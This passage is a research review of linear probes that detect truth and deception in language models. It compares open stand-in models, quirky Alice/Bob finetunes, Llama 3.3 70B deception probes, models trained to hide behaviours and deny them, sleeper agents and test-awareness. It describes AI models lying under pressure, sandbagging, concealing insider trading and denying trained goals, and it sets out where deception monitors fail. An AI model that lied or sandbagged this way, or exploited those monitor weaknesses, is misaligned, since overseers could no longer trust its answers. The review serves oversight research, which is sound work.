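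Every score needs a wording floor from the same training and test split, and an estimate of its uncertainty. Some of the plausible-falsehood sets have fewer than 120 statements, so their scores have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Testing both models on the same statements also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose probes on two models score 90% and 86% on 500 shared statements, with 40 that only the first gets right and 20 that only the second does. The standard error of the four-point difference is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 if the models had been tested on separate sets of 500.

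## Which models best stand in for frontier systems?

Even after a fair comparison of two open models, it is unclear how far the results from either apply to a closed one. As of late 2026, frontier systems are very large chat models post-trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. They reason at length before answering and often work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. Their developers keep the weights closed. In *Telling FIBS*, a study of deception probes, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) could use Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only through the companies' interfaces, so they trained all their probes on open models.

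### What a stand-in needs

No open model matches a frontier system in every respect, so a stand-in should match it in the respects that affect a probe. It should generate text from left to right, because this determines which tokens can carry information about a statement's truth. It should be a chat model, since chat training can separate sycophantic answers from other falsehoods in the hidden states. Size also matters, as the differences between the three Llama 2 models showed.

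The model should produce the false statements itself, because a probe that works on false statements a model reads may not work on its own lies. More accurate models still need to be tested for lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that most frontier models of the time had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure despite scoring well on truthfulness benchmarks.

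To tell a lie from a mistake, researchers also need to know whether a statement is false and whether the model represents it as false. This is fairly easy when a model contradicts something stated earlier in the same conversation. It is much harder when a model denies having a goal that it learned in training, because the same denial could be a lie from one model and honest from another.

| Candidate | Left to right? | Chat training? | Typical size | Own false statements? | Known truth? |
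|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | No | No | Up to about 1.5 billion | No | Yes, for labelled statements |
| Task-finetuned models | Only in the decoder, if there is one | No, only labelled tasks | Up to about 11 billion | Mostly short wrong answers | Yes, for labelled questions |
| Small base decoders | Yes | No | Up to a few billion | Yes, but not as an assistant | Yes, for facts the model knows |
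| Large open chat models | Yes | Yes | 70 billion to about a trillion | Yes | Hard to establish what the model represents |
| Models trained to give wrong answers | Usually | Varies | Mostly up to 70 billion | Yes, by design | Partly built in, but often uncertain |

Encoders are the weakest stand-ins for frontier systems, although they are useful for studying masked-word training. Roger recommended UnifiedQA for getting clean CCS results, but that doesn't mean it resembles a frontier system. Small base decoders share frontier systems' architecture but lack their chat training.

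Large open chat models are the closest match to frontier systems. Their main weakness as stand-ins is that researchers can rarely be sure what the models represent as true. This is easier to establish when a model has been trained to give wrong answers, but its falsehoods are then more artificial.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built an early set of such models, the original Alice and Bob models, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Paulo and colleagues later used the same design to compare Mamba with a transformer.

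Bob's errors follow rules. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given "36 + 21 = 67", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. In another task, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never".

Mallen and colleagues finetuned eight base models separately on each of the 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Six of the base models were from the Pythia family, and the others were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

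The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then applies it to the hardest quarter with Bob. This imitates the case where people can check only easy answers and the model may be untruthful on hard ones. With Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so the probe could learn to track either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that this ambiguity can make a truth probe fail even when the truth is still linearly readable.

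Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the lost accuracy each probe recovered, as a share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers but scored against the correct ones. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. On hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap.

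| Probe | All questions, Alice → Bob | Easy questions with Alice → hard questions with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

CCS doesn't need labels, so researchers could also fit it on all the questions, including those that people can't check. This made it much worse, and it recovered only 15% on Bob's hard questions.

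These figures depend on the choice of layer. Probes in middle layers usually tracked the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore measured how far each probe's AUROC rose above 0.5 on the same kind of questions it was trained on, and chose the earliest layer where this margin was at least 95% of the largest at any layer. If the best layer scored 0.90, for example, they would choose the first layer that scored at least 0.88.

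A probe trained on correct labels could still recover the correct answers from the final layer, with an AUROC of 0.862 when the prompt contained Bob and 0.867 when it contained Alice. The late-layer probes that failed therefore did so because they had learned to predict the model's output instead of the correct answer.

The quirky models are artificial in several ways. A single name determines which rule the model applies, so the switch between truth and error is much cleaner than it is likely to be in practice. The finetuning also taught each model Alice's correct answers on one narrow task, so a probe may partly recover those labels instead of general knowledge. Finally, the models have no reason to mislead anyone, so answering as Bob may be closer to imitating a person with odd beliefs than to lying.

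The results also depend on how the researchers built the models. The main experiments used LoRA, which finetunes a model with only limited changes to its weights. When Mallen and colleagues finetuned all the weights instead, the share recovered by difference of means on the main test fell from 68% to 57%. When they varied the prompt wording for Mistral 7B, the average across all methods fell from 63% to 41%, and CCS recovered nothing.

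Mallen and colleagues mention a harder case that their design doesn't cover, in which a model correctly answers every question that people can check but never uses a process that tracks the truth. A probe trained on those answers might learn something other than truth, and there would be no Alice prompts to show what the model knows.

### Strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used a much larger chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* and tested their probes on replies the model wrote itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the method and described how the training data worked.

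Each training example gives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a statement from the True-False dataset with its last five words removed. A linear probe is trained on the hidden states of the last five tokens to predict which instruction the model received, so the labels don't record whether the statement is true. To score a new reply, the method averages the probe's output over all the reply's tokens.

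The test replies came from three settings: role-play that might involve deceiving someone, a scenario where the model could conceal insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, far above the 0.62 that Ying and colleagues found for sycophantic lies in the same model.

A monitor also needs a threshold, and the results that depend on it were weaker. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive role-playing replies.

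The code had set the threshold by pooling individual token scores from all the ordinary replies, but the probe classifies each reply by its average token score. Suppose 98 ordinary replies have 500 tokens each and low scores, while two have five tokens each and high scores. The two short replies contribute only 10 of about 49,000 tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed can still be low. Both short replies would then exceed it, and the false-alarm rate would be at least 2%.

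The difference matters because deception is probably rare in ordinary use. If 10 of 10,000 replies were deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about seven of them and falsely flag about 100 others.

Llama 3.3 70B meets most of the criteria, but it is no longer a close match for a frontier system. It doesn't reason at length before answering, and Cooney and colleagues cite a capability ranking that places it below a Qwen3.5 model with only 2 billion parameters. It also seems to represent its own behaviour inaccurately. When they asked it about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. If a model doesn't represent its own behaviour accurately, its denials are hard to label as honest or dishonest.

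### The same replies in five small models

A 2026 test used the same replies to study five smaller chat models from the Llama and Gemma families. It trained logistic regression probes at the same relative depth as in the 70-billion-parameter model, but on different data. Each probe was trained on one of the three settings and tested on the other two.

The probes had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the setting they were trained on. Their average across the 30 tests on a different setting was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. They failed most clearly when trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging.

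| Model | AUROC, role-playing → sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 |

All five probes usually scored deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. Reversing the scores would have given AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but a user couldn't know to do this without labelled examples of sandbagging.

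The format of the replies may explain some of this. The role-playing replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging ones answer multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on sandbagging separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in every model, including the one with 1 billion parameters, which suggests that some simple feature of the text reveals the label. The small models also processed replies written by the larger model, so the test doesn't show how they represent their own lies.

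These results show that a probe's training data can determine whether it works at all. They don't contradict the results of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probe learned from instructions attached to simple facts. EleutherAI, a research group, tested five linear probes in a lie-detection contest, and all five gave similarly reversed scores on at least one new dataset.

### Do shared failures in small models predict failures in large ones?

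The same failure in five models is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because every model was given the same replies and every probe in the table was trained on the same 287 role-playing dialogues. A misleading cue in those dialogues would probably make probes fail in much larger models too, but if the failure comes from something that small models represent poorly, it might disappear with size.

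In earlier results, small models only sometimes matched larger ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts did poorly on sycophantic lies in both the small and the large Llama chat model. But in Llama 2, probes transferred between number comparisons much better in the largest model than in the 13-billion-parameter one, and transferred to negated city statements much worse.

Repeating the three-way test on Llama 3.3 70B would help separate the two explanations, and the replies are already public. If the role-playing probe also scored sandbagging backwards on that model, the training data would be the more likely cause.

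Ordinary accuracy is easier to predict than failure. Wu and Wei (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, using 20 base models from five families. For their truth dataset, they made false statements by swapping one detail, such as the branch of the military in which someone served. They defined a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. In the Qwen2.5 family, with a million training labels, the error was about

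$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling in size therefore cuts the error by about 14%. For the 72-billion-parameter model the formula gives 0.059, close to the measured 0.056.

Wu and Wei also fitted such curves to small models and used them to predict larger ones. Predictions for the next size up were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases. In a harder test, they used Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict results at 32 and 72 billion. Across several safety tasks, 68% of these predictions were within 0.02. Assuming the larger models would match the 3-billion-parameter model was this accurate in only 23% of cases.

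Wu and Wei's results are good evidence that results from small models can predict how well a probe will work on a large one, but only within a family and for the same kind of data. Doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral 3. Outsiders usually have no small open models from the same family as a closed frontier system, so they can't estimate how error changes with size in that family. The truth dataset also contains no statements that the models produced themselves, and Wu and Wei didn't test whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood works on another.

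### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. Wu and Wei found that its truth-probe error was 0.044. Based on the trend across ordinary Qwen3.5 models, the expected error is 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion, so its error was like that of an ordinary model of intermediate size. The error for a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model also fell between the values predicted from its total and active parameter counts. This design therefore doesn't seem to prevent truth probes from working, at least on simple facts.

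Cooney and colleagues tested deception probes on 31 open models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. They instructed each model to be honest or to lie about trivia, using 64 different prompts for each. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest.

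The table shows selected models and two probes, both trained separately for each model. One probe uses the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The other reads the hidden state where the model answers yes or no to the question "Did you lie?"

| Model | Goldowsky-Dill method | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.95 | 0.93 |
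| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Probes generally worked better on more capable models, but model size was a poor predictor of how well they worked. Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. With the first method, it also scored 25 points higher than Qwen3-4B, a model of the same size from one generation earlier. Recency and capability may therefore matter more than size. Large models also differ so much from each other that no single one can safely represent the others.

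Lying on instruction may also differ from lying to hide something learned in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 reasoning models, built from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, to have hidden behaviours and deny them. One of the 13 deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. Another answers as if the user were female but denies knowing the user's gender. Because these models reason in writing before they answer, the researchers could keep only the denials where the written reasoning showed that the model knew its denial was false.

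On these models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 (close to guessing) for the Goldowsky-Dill method and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so they still separated many lies from honest answers, but the thresholds set on ordinary conversations no longer worked.

The Goldowsky-Dill method also had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5 when the researchers only instructed a model to hide the user's gender, so training wasn't the whole cause of its poor results. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the instructed version, which makes training the more likely cause of that probe's drop.

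The ground truth in such models is uncertain, because a model trained to make a false statement might come to represent it as true or might repeat it without representing whether it is true. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models and found limited evidence that most of them had the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One model trained to treat users as female assumed they were male in 23% of the new situations tested. The new models did better, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B relied on the trained gender in 78% of such cases.

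Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results from some of the same models. They trained probes on 163,016 labelled conversations, most of them involving a contradiction with something stated earlier. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the one that does badly at maths. More varied training data and probes that combine many tokens and layers may both have helped. However, comparing the probabilities that a model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe, so on these models the probes found little in the hidden states that the output probabilities didn't already show.

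Their other tests covered nine open models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. When agents secretly pursued a second task that the researchers had assigned, probes identified the relevant steps with an AUROC of up to 0.987. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. On Kimi K3, linear probes reached 0.89, while probes that combined information across tokens and layers reached 0.98. A linear probe could therefore understate what is readable in some of the largest models.

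Politically censored answers may be the best available match for the criteria. Some models developed in China had already learned to make false statements about sensitive political events before researchers chose them for testing probes. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. Another AI model labeled the answers, and the test included only those it rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so borderline answers might be harder to classify. The tested models sometimes answered the same questions truthfully, but it is still difficult to prove that they represent the censored account as false.

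### Probes on laboratories' own models

Developers can probe their own closed models, so they don't need a stand-in. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested models that it had trained to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, when a trigger appeared. It trained its probes on generic pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods.

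The explanation was that the hidden states strongly and linearly represented whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour. The deliberate training may have made that feature unusually prominent, as the name "Bob" might do in a quirky model. Anthropic left open whether the same would be true of a model that became deceptive without such training.

Cooney and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) later found that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model. This is direct evidence that good results on Llama 3.3 70B may not carry over to a commercial system, but it comes from a single model that is old by late 2026.

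### Which model for which question?

Researchers can best estimate how well a truth probe would work on a frontier system by testing it on several large, recent chat models from different developers that reason before answering. Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K3 are better candidates than Llama 3.3 70B. The test should include false statements that the models produced themselves. Models trained to hide something are a useful addition, provided researchers check what those models represent as true.

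Small models are better for finding out why a probe works or fails. Mallen and colleagues could finetune 96 of them, and others have trained small models from scratch to watch a truth direction form. Such experiments would be far too expensive at a trillion parameters. Other researchers can also obtain and run small models easily, so they are more likely to find mistakes like the one in the Goldowsky-Dill threshold. But an explanation found in a small model still needs to be checked in a large one, and the smallest model in a family is often the least representative.

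Capable models sometimes suspect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Cooney and colleagues point out that this could happen in tests of lie detectors too, though they knew of no study that had measured it directly. If it does happen, a probe's accuracy in a test wouldn't show how well it works in ordinary use, even if the tested model closely matches the frontier system.

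Open models could also help here, since Read and Bloom (2026) reported one that behaves strategically in alignment tests. Researchers could compare a probe's accuracy on replies where the model's written reasoning mentions being tested with its accuracy on similar replies where it doesn't. A large difference would be a reason to distrust scores from any model that often suspects it is being tested, although a model might suspect this without writing it down.
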